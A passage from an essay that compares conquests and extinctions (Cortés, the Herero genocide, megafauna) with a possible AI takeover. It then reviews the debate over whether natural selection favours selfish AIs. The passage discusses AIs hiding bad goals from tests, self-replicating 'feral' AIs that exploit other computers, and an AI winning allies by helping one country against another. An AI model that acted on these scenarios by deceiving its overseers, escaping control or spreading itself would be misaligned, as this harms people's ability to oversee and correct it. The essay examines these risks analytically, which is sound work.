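In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with several hundred men, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital. His men had steel, horses and guns, but the Aztecs still drove them out of the city in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then reached the city and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, a neighboring state that the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, just after a civil war in the empire.

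The population of the Americas may have fallen by around 90 percent in the century or so after 1492. Disease probably caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labor and hunger made the epidemics worse. In tropical Africa, diseases such as malaria killed Europeans instead, and Europeans controlled only about a tenth of the continent in 1870. By 1914, with quinine, steamships and machine guns, they controlled about nine-tenths. Ethiopia stayed independent partly because it had bought modern rifles and artillery, which it used to defeat an Italian army in 1896.

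Both sides in these conquests were human, so the outcome didn't require a difference in intelligence. Conquest therefore supports the claim that a lead in technology can be decisive, but it isn't evidence that greater intelligence produces such a lead. It also suggests that a small force can win by exploiting its rivals' quarrels. An AI that offered one country help against another might find allies as easily as Cortés did. His Tlaxcalan allies kept some privileges under Spanish rule but still became its subjects.

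Conquerors usually wanted workers, taxes and converts, so they had reason to keep people alive. When they wanted only the land, or feared a revolt, they sometimes tried to kill everyone. In 1904, during an uprising in what is now Namibia, the German general Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found within the colony's borders and to drive the women and children away. The German government withdrew the order after a few weeks, but this was too late to save most of the victims. Historians estimate that up to 80 percent of the Herero and about half of the neighboring Nama died, many of them in the desert or in camps.

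The cases differ both in how the weaker side was harmed and in what made the harm possible.

| Case | Main mechanism | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Absorption, and perhaps a side effect of competition | Small, scattered populations |
| Large mammals | Side effect of hunting | Human weapons and planning, slow breeding, climate in some places |
| Aztecs and Incas | Conquest, with most deaths a side effect of disease | Disease, local allies, technology |
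| Herero and Nama | Deliberate extermination | Modern weapons and an army willing to use them on civilians |
| Smallpox virus | Deliberate extermination | Vaccines and cooperation between governments |
| Gorillas | Coexistence under human control | Human intelligence and culture, and later conservation |

Side effects caused more of the destruction than deliberate extermination did. This fits a leader that is indifferent to its rivals better than one that kills them as a precaution. Precaution was part of the motive in some cases, such as the attack on the Herero, but those victims had already fought back.

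### Natural selection among machines

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AIs could come to compete with people as a new species would, even if nobody gave them a dangerous goal. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AIs meet all three because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell.

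Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favor selfishness, by which he means behavior that helps an agent's own kind spread at the expense of others. This needn't be intentional. Lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because lions that did so left more descendants. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so a company that uses the first AI may do better. Animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or can return the favor. People aren't related to AIs, and may eventually have little to offer them.

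A small advantage can be enough for one kind of AI to outnumber the rest. If it starts at 1 percent of the population and spreads 5 percent faster than the others in each generation, it becomes the majority after about 95 generations. That would take about eight years if a generation lasted a month, or four days if AIs copied themselves every hour.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that people choose which AIs to build and copy, as breeders choose dogs. Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies. Breeders can also choose aggression, as they have with some fighting dogs, and an army might do the same with AI. Whether domesticated AI is safe therefore depends on what people select for.

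Hendrycks anticipated this objection and argues that people's choices are often not free, because a company that picks a safer but less profitable AI may lose to one that doesn't. He considers nearly all industrial AI development to be a kind of natural selection already. That seems too strong. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because crashes are obvious and passengers, regulators and insurers punish airlines for them. Competition is more likely to favor dangerous AIs if the danger stays hidden until late or falls mostly on people who aren't customers.

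AI may also be harder to breed safely than dogs. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", explains that farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their control over an animal's breeding. Companies select AIs for cognitive ability, which may help an AI escape control. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who wrote the paper, add that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behavior, so they could miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing, yet the AI would fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

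In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genes. That is true, but the dogs they bred weren't trying to pass a test, as an AI might be. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness began. This is a good objection to the evolutionary argument on its own. But ordinary training might produce the first bad goal, as it has produced cheating, and selection could then favor the AIs that hid such goals best.

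All of them agree that AIs would be much more dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human control. Selection would then favor whatever survived and spread, whether or not people liked it. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These abilities came from training rather than evolution. Exact copies can't evolve because there are no differences to select, but evolution could begin if the copies could change and pass on the changes.

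Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But most parasites depend on their hosts. A fungus that infects many kinds of amphibians has probably driven about 90 species to extinction, partly because it can live on other species. Feral AIs might depend on people only until machines could maintain themselves.

### How far the comparisons reach

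All these cases come from one planet, and in nearly all of them the stronger side was human. Ten extinctions caused by humans aren't ten independent tests of how intelligent beings behave, and might be closer to one repeated test of how humans behave. A kinder or crueler species might have left a very different record. Earth's history also can't show how common kinder or crueler species would be elsewhere in the universe, where expansion might favor some types over others.

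Shared ancestry affected these outcomes as well. Neanderthals could have children with modern humans, and Europeans could infect Native Americans. A machine could not ordinarily interbreed with humans or infect them, though it might design a disease. Close relatives also tend to need the same food and land, which makes competition worse.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the comparisons fail because living things and language models get their motives differently. Living things must find food and avoid danger to survive, and natural selection gave them drives to do so. Language models get their goals from users' requests, so in his view they have no urge to survive or dominate. This is a good reason not to expect a machine to be jealous or territorial. But hunters killed the last sea cows without being jealous of them, so it is a weaker reason to expect a machine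 to be harmless.

Humans' treatment of other species has changed, too. Most countries now have laws to protect endangered animals, and a ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Wolves have returned to parts of Europe where people had once paid bounties for killing them. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to over 600 by 2016. In that time, people became richer, learned more about the animals and came to care about them, though human brains didn't improve.

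This gives some hope that a powerful species can learn restraint, but humans took a very long time to learn it. Most of the largest land mammals were extinct thousands of years before anyone passed a law to protect them. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of mammals by weight, according to Boudry and Friederich, and many livestock live in conditions few people would choose for an animal they cared about. The gorillas of the Virungas are safer than they were, but they live in parks whose borders people drew.
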